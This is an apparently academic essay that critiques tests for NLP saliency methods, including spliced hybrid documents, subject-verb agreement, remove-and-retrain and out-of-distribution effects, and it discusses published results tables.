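A positive review can contain a complaint. Angelidis and Lapata (2017), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, print a four-star restaurant review whose writer liked the staff and the clean rooms but found it "disappointing" that the food was lukewarm. If that word is the main reason a classifier labels a hybrid negative, a faithful method will highlight it, and the test will count this as a miss because the word comes from a positive review. Negative reviews can also contain praise, as in a two-star review from the same paper that calls a chocolate shake "divine".

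In *Discovering fine-grained sentiment with latent variable structured prediction models*, Täckström and McDonald (2011) measured how common such sentences are. They sorted reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, music and video games by the same star ratings as Poerner et al., and two annotators judged the sentiment of each sentence.

| Reviews | Positive sentences | Negative sentences | Neutral or other |
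| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive (4–5 stars) | 53% | 8% | 39% |
| Negative (1–2 stars) | 5% | 62% | 33% |

These rates give a rough ceiling for pointing accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels a hybrid positive, and the hybrid has six sentences from positive reviews and four from negative ones. On average, the six contain 3.18 positive sentences and the four contain 0.20. If the strongest evidence is equally likely to be in any positive sentence, it comes from a positive review 94% of the time (3.18/3.38). With six sentences from negative reviews, four from positive ones and a negative prediction, the figure is 92%. LIMSSE scored .91 to .94 on the Yelp classifiers, so it may have been about as accurate as a faithful method could be. The ceiling isn't exact, since one version of integrated gradients reached .96. Restaurant reviews may also differ from reviews of video games, and the annotators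 may have judged some sentences differently than the classifier would.

Neutral sentences cause the opposite error, an undeserved hit. One of Täckström and McDonald's reviews includes the sentence "This is my third Bluetooth device in as many years", which is neither praise nor criticism of the product. In the six-four hybrid, 64% of the neutral sentences come from positive reviews, so a method that always picked a word from a neutral sentence would score .64 without finding any evidence. That is close to the random baseline on Yelp, so correcting for chance removes nearly all of this credit. Angelidis and Lapata found that neutral sentences are about equally common at every star rating, so the source label carries almost no information about them.

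In the newsgroup corpus, a word in a post on one topic can signal another. The sci.electronics post with the surname "Kolstad" also jokes about gravity, photons and a doppler shift, and the corpus has a separate group about space. Suppose a classifier assigns a hybrid containing this joke to sci.space because of "gravity". A faithful method points to "gravity", which counts as a miss if another sentence in the hybrid comes from sci.space. If none does, the discard rule removes the hybrid. The newsgroup classifiers mislabelled more than a quarter of ordinary posts, so they must often treat words in a post on one topic as evidence for another.

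Evidence can also span several sentences. Täckström and McDonald's annotators marked "Is this good? No." as negative, although their software had split it into two sentences. Shuffling would separate them, leaving "Is this good?" with a negative source label and a word that most classifiers would count as positive. Shuffling can also create evidence that was in neither source document. If "Would I go back?" from a negative review ends up just before "Absolutely!" from a positive one, the pair favours "positive", but the first sentence has a negative source label.

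Poerner and her co-authors argue that methods can still be compared when the right answer is imperfect. This is less convincing when the evidence spans sentences, because LIMSSE mostly measures sentences separately, while LRP traces what a recurrent network carried from one sentence to the next. If the network combined "Would I go back?" with "Absolutely!", LRP could be more faithful than LIMSSE and still score worse.

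### Scoring hits without consulting the classifier

A method that used nothing from the classifier except its prediction could probably do well on hybrid documents. Suppose the method counts how much more often each word occurs in one newsgroup than in the others, then highlights the word in each hybrid that is most typical of the predicted class. Words typical of hockey posts mostly occur in sentences from hockey posts, so the highlighted word would usually come from a post in the predicted class.

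Suppose the classifier had learned to recognise hockey posts by one frequent contributor's signature. In a hybrid document with the signature in one hockey sentence and "goalie" in another, the word list would select "goalie" and score a hit, although the classifier had not used that word.

The 2018 experiment compared methods on hybrids only with random pointing, which is much easier to beat than a word list. A word list would have shown how much of an accuracy of .85 or .90 a method can get from the data alone. The random-weights check from the mosaic tests would also detect the word list, because the list's accuracy would stay high when the classifier's weights were random. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, consider it sensible to require that explanations change when the weights do, but add that passing such checks cannot prove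 an explanation faithful. A method's output could change with the weights and still misidentify what the classifier used.

### Labels that survive cutting

The assumption also limits which tasks the test suits. The sentences of a post about motorcycles are still mostly about motorcycles when separated, and those of a review keep much of its sentiment, but many other labels no longer apply once the document is split up.

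In natural language inference, for example, a classifier decides whether one text follows from another, so each label belongs to a pair of texts. "It rains heavily today" entails "it rains today", but the second sentence has no source label of its own to record. Splicing it to a different first sentence creates a new pair that someone would have to label.

Lyu and colleagues mention in another context that some classifiers do decently on inference datasets even when given only the second text, because words such as "not" tend to go with one label. For such a classifier, single sentences would carry usable evidence, so one could build hybrids from them. But the tester would have to know beforehand that the classifier took this shortcut, which is what the saliency method is meant to reveal.

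Toxicity is an in-between case. Bastings and colleagues point out that a single toxic phrase makes a text toxic, whereas the dominant sentiment decides the label of a film review. If a classifier labels a hybrid toxic, the toxic phrase should come from a toxic comment, so the source label is a good guide to what the classifier used. If it labels the hybrid harmless, the source label is nearly useless, because a toxic comment may consist mostly of harmless sentences. A tester could therefore score only the hybrids that the classifier labels toxic.

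Later researchers who used the design, such as Wang and colleagues, have mostly applied it to suitable tasks. Sydorova and colleagues could extend it to question answering because their network received its evidence as separate facts.

### The subject-verb agreement experiment

Poerner and her co-authors anticipated the objection and proposed hybrid documents only for small-context tasks, which a classifier can solve by finding and weighing short, self-contained cues. In the same paper, they proposed a second test for large-context tasks, which depend on relations between distant words.

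One example is the choice of a singular or plural verb. After "the children in the green house said that the big telescope", the verb must agree with "telescope". After "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope", it must agree with "children". Neither the words around "children" nor those just before the verb are enough to determine which noun the verb agrees with.

The test uses ordinary Wikipedia sentences, so it involves no splicing:

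1. Cut the sentence off just before the verb.
2. Have a classifier predict from the remaining words whether the verb is singular or plural.
3. Find the word that the saliency method scores highest for the predicted number.
4. If the prediction is correct, count a hit when that word is the subject of the verb.

This test doesn't need new annotation either, because software finds the subjects. Poerner and her co-authors trained four small recurrent and quasi-recurrent networks and tested the saliency methods on well over a million correct predictions from each. They added a baseline that always picks the last word before the verb. LIMSSE, integrated gradients and gradient times input explain the raw score in this table, and occlusion masks one word at a time.

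| Method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | .90 | .90 | .86 | .91 |
| DeepLIFT | .91 | .90 | .85 | .91 |
| Cell decomposition | .84 | .87 | .86 | .90 |
| Occlusion | .91 | .85 | .86 | .86 |
| Integrated gradients | .90 | .87 | .78 | .84 |
| Gradient times input | .81 | .62 | .73 | .56 |
| LIMSSE | .62 | .62 | .67 | .63 |
| Gradient norm | .48 | .23 | .63 | .19 |
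| Last word | .66 | .67 | .66 | .67 |
| Random word | .27 | .27 | .27 | .27 |

LIMSSE, the best method on hybrid documents, did worse on subject-verb agreement than the last-word baseline for three of the four networks and beat it by one point for the fourth. The phrase "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]" illustrates why. The classifier would probably predict "singular" from "the link provided" and from "the editor above". The linear model that LIMSSE fits to such fragments therefore assigns relevance to both nouns, although only "link" determines the verb's number.

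LIMSSE did much better on the roughly 20,000 sentences for which the classifiers chose the wrong number. Here a hit meant pointing to any noun with the predicted number. LIMSSE scored .52 to .55, not far below LRP's .52 to .63, while always choosing the last word scored .21 to .27. So LIMSSE finds words that push the classifier towards singular or plural, but it misses the relation between a noun and the verb.

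Occlusion, by contrast, did poorly on several of the hybrid classifiers but had some of the best results on agreement. This fits the earlier explanation of its failures, since a sentence normally contains its subject only once.

Poerner and her co-authors therefore recommend LRP and DeepLIFT, but not LIMSSE, for large-context tasks, which fairly answers the charge that they overgeneralised from hybrid documents. But their distinction is between tasks, and the suitability of a saliency method depends on how a particular classifier solves the task. A large transformer could use long-range relations even to judge a film review, for example when the first sentence marks everything after it as a quotation from someone else. The two tests also leave out inference and multi-step reasoning, where nobody can name one word as the right answer.

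### Is the subject the right answer?

The agreement test assumes that a classifier which gets the verb right has used the subject. Poerner et al. concede an exception in "few if any events in history [are]", where "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb although it is not a noun.

In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) observes that Poerner and her co-authors assume the model behaves sensibly and use that assumption to judge the methods. Hao does the reverse, trusting LRP and using it to judge the model, a larger LSTM that predicts the next word. Hao counts how often the subject has the largest absolute relevance.

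| Example (the last word is the verb to predict) | Model chose the right form | Subject had the largest relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |

Across ten sentence types, the model was more accurate where LRP picked the subject more often (a correlation of .65). Hao takes this as evidence that the model matches verbs with their subjects. But the third row casts doubt on the idea that LRP is wrong whenever it picks something other than the subject. The model was almost always right about "swim", and LRP usually gave the largest relevance to something other than "farmers". A model could copy the number from "smile", a plural verb that shares its subject with "swim".

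The article "the" often had as much relevance as the nouns, which Hao calls unexpected because "the" has the same form with singular and plural nouns. This may be partly explained by Hao's finding that capitalising the first word raised the model's accuracy on the "surgeon" type from 65% to 84%. Hao suggests that a capitalised "The" helps the model to tell which noun is likely to be the subject. If so, some of the relevance on "The" was correct, and the agreement test would have counted it as a mistake.

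Ding and Koehn (2021) found a similar case in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*. A small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb after "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". All three saliency methods tested gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject. The methods may all have been wrong, or the model may have relied on that noun to predict the verb.

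Ding and Koehn adapted the agreement test for their own comparison and classified it as a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also noticed that a language model's predictions depend on more than one kind of evidence. After "At the polling station people", the word "people" makes the next verb plural, but "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". They therefore replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only grammatical number or gender.

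Separate tests measured faithfulness. One swaps a noun for another of the same number or gender, which should not change how the model decides, and measures the correlation between the word scores before and after the swap. The two kinds of test could disagree. On one set of sentences with the LSTM, SmoothGrad passed the agreement test 95% of the time and integrated gradients 89%, but the correlation after swaps was only about .49 for SmoothGrad and about .7 for integrated gradients. This shows that a method can pick the expected noun while its other scores shift for no good reason, though stable scores would not prove faithfulness either.

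### Human reasoning or the classifier's?

Bastings and her co-authors list the 2018 paper among studies that use human reasoning as a stand-in for the right answer. Its authors, however, reject human judgement as the standard.

The description fits the agreement experiment well, because the test checks whether the explanation agrees with a rule people know about English, that the subject determines the verb. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) shows why this kind of check is risky. A question-answering model trained with questions kept the same prediction for a large share of examples after the researchers removed the question. A faithful explanation of that model often shouldn't mark words in the question as important, although a human annotator surely would.

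The description fits hybrid documents only in part. Nobody decides which words in a hybrid ought to matter, so a top score on "Kolstad" can count as a hit. But people did supply the source labels, by giving star ratings or by choosing a newsgroup to post in. Hybrid documents therefore avoid Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to letting people judge explanations, but only partly avoid their objection to human labels, since the sentences still need labels even though the hybrid as a whole does not.

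The test tends to penalise accurate explanations of the classifier's mistakes, which are often the explanations a developer most needs. Suppose the classifier treats "I could have killed for another slice", from a positive review, as strong evidence for "negative". A faithful method reports this and is marked wrong, because the source label records what the classifier should have found in the sentence. The problem should be small on Yelp, where the classifiers made few mistakes on whole reviews, and larger on the newsgroups.

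As with the photograph mosaics, a miss can therefore come from the classifier or from the saliency method. A classifier that relies on unexpected words is less likely to cause a miss on hybrid documents than on a human word list, because the source label covers a whole sentence rather than particular words.

### Two classifiers with the same prediction

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, raise a more general problem with tests that have one fixed right answer for each input. Such tests reward a saliency method for giving the same explanation of every model in a Rashomon set, which is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways. They argue that an explanation should depend on the model it explains, a principle they call model relativism. They criticise image tests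 that reward a method for selecting the "correct" region whether or not the model used it, and cite Zhang and colleagues' pointing game as one example.

This partly applies to hybrid documents. The classifier affects which words count as hits only through its predicted class. That improves on a fixed box around an object, because the hits change with the prediction. But the same words count as hits for any two classifiers that make the same prediction, however differently they reached it.

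Suppose a hybrid contains "The dumplings were superb" and "Our waiter was lovely", both from positive reviews. Classifier A relies on "superb" and classifier B on "lovely", and both predict "positive". A faithful method ranks "superb" highest for A and "lovely" highest for B, and scores two hits. A method that ranks "superb" highest both times also scores two hits, although it is wrong about B, so the test cannot tell the two methods apart. Still, the test pushes methods towards a single answer less strongly than Rawal and her co-authors' argument implies, because any word in the right sentences counts as a hit.

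The hybrid test has this fault even if one accepts, as some researchers do, the axiom of implementation invariance, under which two models with the same output for every possible input must receive the same explanation. Classifiers A and B agree on this hybrid but would disagree on a text that contained only "lovely", so the axiom doesn't apply to them. Lyu and colleagues reject the axiom itself, because different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list by quite different procedures.

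In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), Rawal and her co-authors introduce AXE, an alternative for data in tables. For each case, AXE keeps only the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, finds the most similar cases on those inputs, and checks whether the model's predictions for those cases match its prediction for the original. They tested AXE on ten models that decided by race or gender but were built to make LIME or SHAP show a harmless input as the most important. AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading one for all ten. Of two measures based on how the output changes when the inputs are altered, one failed on three of the models and the other on seven.

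AXE has a similar limit, however. It uses the data, the predictions and the explanations, and never runs the model on new inputs. If two models make identical predictions on the whole dataset, any given set of explanations gets the same AXE score for both, so AXE can distinguish models in a Rashomon set only where their predictions differ.

Because the hybrid test takes its right answers from the data, it can show that a method often points to the wrong kind of text, but not that the method's explanation of a particular classifier is correct. Running the classifier on each sentence separately would make the test depend more on the classifier. The top word would then count as a hit only if it was in a sentence that the classifier scores highly for the predicted class. In the misread review, "killed" would correctly count as a hit for "negative". However, this version would favour methods such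 as LIMSSE, which also run the classifier on short pieces of text, and it would give the wrong answer whenever a classifier combined evidence from several sentences.

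## Are spliced documents too unlike the training data?

Even if every source label is right, a hybrid document is unlike the training data. The classifier learned from Yelp reviews in which one customer describes one business, whereas one hybrid that Poerner and colleagues print goes from a warm recommendation to an unanswered message from somebody's boyfriend, and then to frozen yogurt and pork shoulder. A saliency method might therefore explain the classifier's decisions well on hybrids but badly on real reviews.

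The objection is that the test ranks saliency methods on spliced documents, while users need to know how the methods rank on ordinary ones. Splicing could make the two rankings differ for two reasons.

A classifier may process hybrid documents differently from real reviews. Suppose a recurrent network has learned that "but" weakens whatever the customer said just before. In a hybrid, the sentence before "but" is often unrelated, so the classification may depend on a few strong words. A method that finds strong words would then do well on hybrids, while a method that traces relations between sentences might do better on real reviews. The hybrid scores would be correct, but they would measure how well each method explains behavior that users rarely encounter.

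The saliency method may also fail differently on hybrids than on ordinary posts, even if the classifier relies on the same words in both. An LSTM's gradients shrink when its memory grows large. In an ordinary hockey post, most sentences add evidence for hockey, so the memory may grow larger than in a hybrid whose sentences come from eight topics. Gradient times input could then do better on hybrids than on ordinary posts.

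Neither effect would change the ranking if it raised or lowered every method's accuracy by the same amount, but splicing might help some methods more than others.

### Intact sentences

Poerner and her co-authors reply to part of this objection when they compare their test with word deletion. Deleting words breaks a text's syntax, which may produce artefacts. They describe hybrid documents as "syntactically intact (though semantically incoherent at the document level)".

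How much this helps depends on the classifier. The CNN works on five-word windows, so changing the order of sentences affects only the windows that cross a join. In a document of ten fifteen-word sentences, 36 of the 146 windows cross a join, and ordinary reviews also have windows that cross from one sentence to the next. A hybrid therefore consists mostly of windows like those in the CNN's training data, in an unusual mixture.

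The reply is weaker for recurrent networks, which carry information from each sentence into the next, and for transformers, which can relate any two words in the text. These classifiers may not combine the sentences in the usual way, even if each sentence is intact.

The subject-verb agreement test largely avoids the problem, because its classifiers trained on the same kind of sentence that the test uses.

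### The same problem in deletion tests

Researchers have studied distribution shift mostly in deletion tests, where it does more direct harm. Two common scores compare the probability of the predicted class on the full text with its probability on an altered version. For sufficiency, the tester keeps only the words the saliency method ranks highest, and the probability should barely fall. For comprehensiveness, the tester removes those words, and the probability should fall a lot. If damage to the text lowers the probability by itself, comprehensiveness goes up and the method looks better than it is.

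Hybrid documents don't have this flaw, because a hit depends on the source label, not on how much the classifier's output changes. A hybrid's strangeness may make the result irrelevant to ordinary documents, but the test doesn't count that strangeness as a success for the saliency method.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say they think the usual objection to deletion tests is too weak. They reply to Hooker and colleagues that there is no ambiguity about why a single trained model's performance falls, since replacing certain words changed its output. For the altered text to be familiar, the model would have needed different training data, which would have made it a different model.

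Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output may depend heavily on accidents such as the random weights the network had before training. Their hypothetical example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score a word, the saliency method replaces it with the mask token and measures the change in the output. The mask token never occurred in the training data, so the model's output for it is largely accidental, and this output affects the score of every word in the dictionary.

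Hybrids leave less room for such accidents, because the classifier has learned from data how much "superb" counts towards "positive". But it has not learned how to combine "superb" with a complaint about some other business. To measure how much chance matters, one could train several classifiers from different random starting weights and check whether they agree on hybrids as often as on ordinary documents. The 2018 experiment could not show this, because it used one trained network for each design and corpus.

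Hase and colleagues also tested a remedy. During training they added a second copy of every text, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden at random. This raised accuracy on texts with randomly hidden tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how some explanation methods compared with each other. These are sufficiency scores (lower is better) for four of the eight methods on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

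| Method | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained with hidden tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Gradient search | 17.6 | 34.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors looks for a small set of words that almost always produces the same prediction, and gradient search uses gradients to look for a set that preserves the prediction. LIME went from third to first of these four methods once the altered texts were familiar to the model, which is direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs can distort a ranking.

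On three of the four other datasets in the same comparison, however, the four methods kept the same order, and on the fourth only the last two switched places. A search method that Hase and colleagues propose had the best sufficiency on all five datasets, with both kinds of model.

### Ordinary texts from another source

Even an intact text can be unlike the training data. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one collection of reviews and tested saliency methods on others. They expected explanations to become less faithful on the unfamiliar collections, but in many cases the faithfulness scores rose.

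Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT on Yelp reviews and tested it on sentences from SST-2's parent collection of film reviews. One method they tested was scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients. Its sufficiency score, where higher is better, rose from .32 to .45. But the score for words picked at random rose from .23 to .41, so the method's lead over random choice fell from .09 to .04. They call such increases misleading and recommend comparing every method with a random baseline on the same texts.

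Scaled attention nevertheless had the highest sufficiency and comprehensiveness on all eighteen combinations of training and test collections. The order of the other methods was less stable. For the classifier trained on Yelp, plain attention had higher sufficiency than DeepLIFT on Yelp and IMDB, but slightly lower on the short film-review sentences.

The random baseline for hybrids can't show whether splicing has changed the classifier's behaviour, because the words come from the same source documents however the classifier combines them.

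### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy for deletion tests is remove and retrain, or ROAR. For text it works as follows:

1. Run the saliency method on every training and test document.
2. Mask the 10% of words that it ranks highest in each document.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training documents and measure its accuracy on the masked test documents.
4. Repeat with larger percentages, and compare the results with those for random masking.

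If the method finds important words, accuracy should fall more than with random masking. The fall can't be due to the masked texts being unfamiliar, because the new classifier was trained on them.

Redundant evidence can make this test give the wrong result too. In their 2021 paper, Madsen and colleagues use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the original classifier relied on "great" and a faithful method ranks it first. A new classifier trained without "great" can learn to use "liked" and remain just as accurate, so the method appears to have failed. Their version, Recursive ROAR, reruns the saliency method on each new classifier before masking more words. "Liked" should then rank first and be masked in the next round.

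They applied it to an LSTM with attention and to RoBERTa on eight datasets, and no saliency method was consistently the most faithful. The result depended on both the classifier and the task, which is a separate reason to be careful about applying any ranking to a new setting, even when all the test inputs resemble the training data.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found a further distortion caused by negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so strong evidence against a class stays in. In a hypothetical set of film reviews, removing the highest-scored words would leave a positive review with its few complaints and a negative one with its few words of praise. A new classifier trained on what remains can learn to associate complaints with positive reviews, so its accuracy may stay high even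 though the saliency method found the right words.

Cai and colleagues compared three gradient-based methods on three image datasets. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal when 90% of the features were removed. When they instead kept only the top-ranked 10% and retrained on that, integrated gradients did best on every dataset. They also proposed a version that needs less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds.

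The case for the new procedure is partly circular. It rests partly on integrated gradients coming first, as the researchers expected from theory, but the test is meant to find out whether that expectation is correct. In a larger experiment with an image transformer, integrated gradients did hardly better than random selection. The researchers attribute this to possible faults in integrated gradients, such as contributions that cancel out along the path from the baseline.

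ROAR can't settle whether hybrid rankings carry over to ordinary documents, because it removes one source of error but adds others, and it tests a new classifier. More direct evidence comes from how the 2018 classifiers behaved on hybrids and on ordinary posts.

### What the classifiers did with hybrids

If splicing had badly disrupted the newsgroup classifiers, they would often have predicted a topic that none of the ten sentences came from. Poerner and her co-authors discarded the hybrids where this happened, which were 14% to 20% of the total.

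A classifier that was completely confused by hybrids might pick one of twenty equally common topics at random. Each of a hybrid's ten sentences would then have a 19 in 20 chance of coming from some other topic, so the classifier would pick a topic that none of them came from (19/20)¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. The real classifiers made this mistake far less often, so they were clearly responding to the hybrids' content.

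One can also make a rough comparison with ordinary posts. Suppose that a classifier picks a topic that is really present with probability a, and otherwise guesses at random among all twenty. The discard rate would then be

discard rate = (1 − a) × 0.60

Discard rates of 14% and 20% correspond to a ≈ .77 and .67, respectively. The same classifiers labelled between 70.5% and 73.5% of ordinary test posts correctly. The two ranges overlap, as one would expect if hybrids were about as hard to classify as ordinary posts.

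This agreement is only suggestive. A classifier's mistakes aren't uniform guesses, since it is more likely to confuse hockey with baseball than with cryptography. A hybrid also has sentences from about eight topics, and choosing any of them counts as correct. Most importantly, choosing a topic that is present doesn't show that the classifier chose it in the usual way. The discard rates are therefore evidence that the classifier isn't severely confused, but they can't rule out the subtler change, in which it relies on single strong words instead of relations between sentences.

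The Yelp figure of less than 0.1% is much less informative, because on Yelp the discard rule applies only to hybrids whose sentences all share a label. If 65% of the sentences came from positive reviews, about 1.3% of hybrids would be entirely positive and almost none entirely negative. Even a classifier that guessed at random would then have fewer than 1% of its hybrids discarded.

Zhang, Yang and Yang (2022), in *TreeMix*, give an example of a sentiment classifier going wrong on a splice. A BERT model trained on SST-2 correctly classified "This film is good and everyone loves it" and "This film is poor and I do not like it", each with 99% confidence. When they joined the first half of the first sentence to the second half of the second, making "This film is good and I do not like it", the model was again 99% confident in its label, which they consider neither correct nor plausible for such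 a mixed sentence.

A hybrid test can still work when the label is implausible, but the extreme confidence is more worrying. It suggests that classifiers may not weigh conflicting evidence as gradually as a mixed text seems to require. However, this is one example, chosen to illustrate a weakness, and its join falls in the middle of a sentence, whereas hybrid documents are joined only between sentences.

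### Hybrids and ordinary posts compared

Poerner and her co-authors also ran every saliency method on the small benchmark of newsgroup posts for which a person had listed the relevant words. These posts are unspliced and the classifiers are the same, so comparing the two sets of results gives some idea of how well the rankings of methods on hybrids carry over to ordinary documents. Each cell gives the accuracy on hybrids, then on the annotated posts.

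| Method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM | CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMSSE, raw score | .85 / .85 | .87 / .84 | .83 / .76 | .86 / .84 | .89 / .82 |
| LRP | .82 / .85 | .83 / .72 | .79 / .74 | .85 / .81 | .89 / .79 |
| DeepLIFT | .82 / .84 | .83 / .72 | .78 / .70 | .84 / .81 | .89 / .80 |
| Cell decomposition | .75 / .54 | .79 / .36 | .77 / .72 | .80 / .51 | – |
| LIMSSE, black-box | .78 / .52 | .81 / .53 | .78 / .53 | .80 / .54 | .84 / .57 |
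| Integrated gradients | .81 / .82 | .68 / .64 | .60 / .21 | .68 / .26 | .89 / .80 |
| Gradient times input | .79 / .80 | .76 / .70 | .59 / .14 | .72 / .47 | .89 / .79 |
| Occlusion, one word | .78 / .77 | .73 / .49 | .60 / .19 | .77 / .10 | .82 / .65 |
| Gradient norm | .45 / .26 | .47 / .31 | .25 / .07 | .33 / .18 | .79 / .74 |
| Random baseline | .20 / .09 | .19 / .09 | .22 / .06 | .22 / .06 | .21 / .08 |

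LRP and LIMSSE with the raw score still score high on whole posts. The two tests also rank the methods similarly. Across the nine methods in the table (eight for the CNN), the rank correlation between the tests is .96 on the GRU, .94 on the LSTM, .89 on the QLSTM, .78 on the QGRU and .77 on the CNN, where 1 means an identical order. Correlations this high would be surprising if splicing had changed the ranking much.

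Some methods nevertheless score much lower. Cell decomposition drops from .79 to .36 on the QGRU, and from fifth to eighth among the nine methods. Poerner and her co-authors attribute this to the design of the quasi-recurrent networks, not the splicing. These networks compute their memory from windows of five words, so cell decomposition can credit the wrong word within the right window. This error usually still counts as a hit on a hybrid, but on an annotated post it does so only if the annotator listed the credited word.

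That explanation fits the QGRU and the QLSTM. It also fits the LSTM, which has no such windows and where cell decomposition's score falls only from .77 to .72. But it can't be complete, because the GRU has no such windows either, and cell decomposition's score there falls from .75 to .54. The black-box version of LIMSSE falls by 25 to 28 points on every classifier, perhaps also because it often picks a neighbour of the right word.

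The gradient methods' results on the LSTM are harder to explain in this way. Gradient times input falls from .59 to .14 on the LSTM but stays level on the GRU, at .79 and .80. The same annotator's lists were used for both classifiers, so stricter scoring alone would not produce such different results. Saturation would cause this pattern if the LSTM's memory grew larger on whole posts, which have steady evidence for one topic, than on mixed hybrids. In that case, hybrids would make gradient methods on LSTMs look better than they are. A failing gradient method may also tend to select a word near the right one on the LSTM, which only the hybrid test would reward.

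The comparison can't show which of these explanations is right, because the tests differ in scoring as well as splicing. Accuracy could fall because splicing had inflated the method's score, because the method is imprecise within a sentence, or because it picked words that mattered to the classifier but not to the annotator. Agreement between the tests is ambiguous too, since a method could do well on both by picking words typical of a topic.

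The annotated posts also differ from the training data. Poerner and her co-authors removed headers and quotations from the training posts, but the annotated post they print still has its sender, subject line and organisation. The benchmark is also small, so an accuracy of .80 has a margin of error of roughly 6 or 7 points.

A better experiment would splice the annotated posts themselves and test the saliency methods against the same word lists on both the whole and spliced versions, so that only the splicing changed.

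### Odd sentences with known evidence

Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, ran a similar experiment on language models to find out whether someone would choose a different saliency method after testing on natural sentences instead of odd ones.

The odd sentences came from BLiMP, a collection for testing grammar. One of them is "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", which people are unlikely to write. The model has to choose between "hasn't" and "haven't". "A niece" is the evidence for the singular, and "senators" is a distractor. Like a hybrid document, the sentence is grammatical but doesn't make sense.

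To get natural sentences, Serrano prompted each model to write its own, asking for ones in which a mistake in subject-verb agreement would be likely. Serrano kept at least 100 suitable sentences for each model and marked the evidence in them by hand. An internet search for 20 sentences from each set found no exact matches, so the models had probably not copied them from their training data.

Serrano used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, to check that the two sets differed in familiarity. A perplexity of 100 corresponds roughly to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at each step.

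The three models, Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo, each had about seven billion parameters. The two saliency methods were gradient times input and a gradient norm that sums the absolute values of the slopes. Both were used to explain why the model preferred one verb form to the other. The score is the share of the preceding tokens one must go through, from the highest-ranked down, before reaching the first piece of evidence, so a lower score is better.

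| Model and sentences | Perplexity | Gradient times input | Gradient norm | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, BLiMP | 176 | .54 | .35 | .53 |
| Llama 2, own sentences | 26 | .35 | .34 | .44 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 946 | .50 | .32 | .53 |
| Mistral, own sentences | 43 | .41 | .21 | .45 |
| OLMo, BLiMP | 515 | .54 | .50 | .54 |
| OLMo, own sentences | 43 | .43 | .52 | .41 |

Serrano concludes that the recommendations are the same for both kinds of sentence: the gradient norm for Llama 2 and Mistral, and neither method for OLMo. There was no evidence in the experiment that testing on unfamiliar sentences leads to a different choice, although Serrano leaves open whether this holds for other models and other points of grammar.

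The scores behind the choices are less stable. For Llama 2, the norm's lead over gradient times input shrank from 19 points on the BLiMP sentences to one point on the model's own sentences. Someone who tested only on BLiMP would conclude that gradient times input was useless for this model, but on natural sentences it was about as good as the norm. For OLMo, the two methods swapped ranks, although neither was useful. The best method may therefore stay the same across distributions even when the gaps between methods change, and one needs those gaps to decide whether a method that takes less compute is good enough.

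Changing the kind of evidence had a larger effect. Serrano had the models generate sentences that name a book and its main character, such as *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and Dorothy, where the title is the evidence for the name. These sentences were about as predictable for the models as the agreement sentences they had generated, with perplexities of 17 to 38.

| Model | Gradient times input | Gradient norm | Random order |
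| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | .24 | .34 | .21 |
| Mistral | .18 | .26 | .15 |
| OLMo | .23 | .38 | .24 |

The norm was the best choice for agreement in two of the three models, but here it was worse than random order in all three. Gradient times input did better than the norm but not clearly better than random. Mistral's set had only 38 sentences, because the model kept returning to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The book sentences were also longer, but when Serrano looked at the shorter half of each set, the recommendations for Llama 2 and Mistral still differed from those for agreement.

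For hybrid documents, this suggests that mismatched tasks are a bigger risk than strange text. Someone who wants to explain a topic classifier is probably better off with odd texts about topics than with natural sentences about grammar. However, Serrano's evidence covers only two gradient methods on models that predict the next token, with texts no longer than a sentence or so. It can't show what happens when a classifier has to combine ten unrelated sentences.

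### Training on spliced or masked text

If the problem is that the classifier's training data contained no spliced text, one remedy is to add some. Zhang and colleagues showed that this is practical with TreeMix, which replaces a phrase in one training sentence with a phrase from another and labels the result in proportion to the number of words from each. For example, the negative sentence "They will find little interest in this poor film" becomes "They will find little interest in this touching love story". Seven of the ten words come from the negative sentence and three from a positive one, so the label is 70% negative and 30% positive. Training on such sentences along with the originals raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences by about one point.

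Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve classifiers and did not test saliency methods, but the same rule would work for hybrid documents. A hybrid with 60% of its words from positive reviews would be labeled 60% positive. With enough of these hybrids in the training data, hybrids would no longer be unusual inputs for the classifier.

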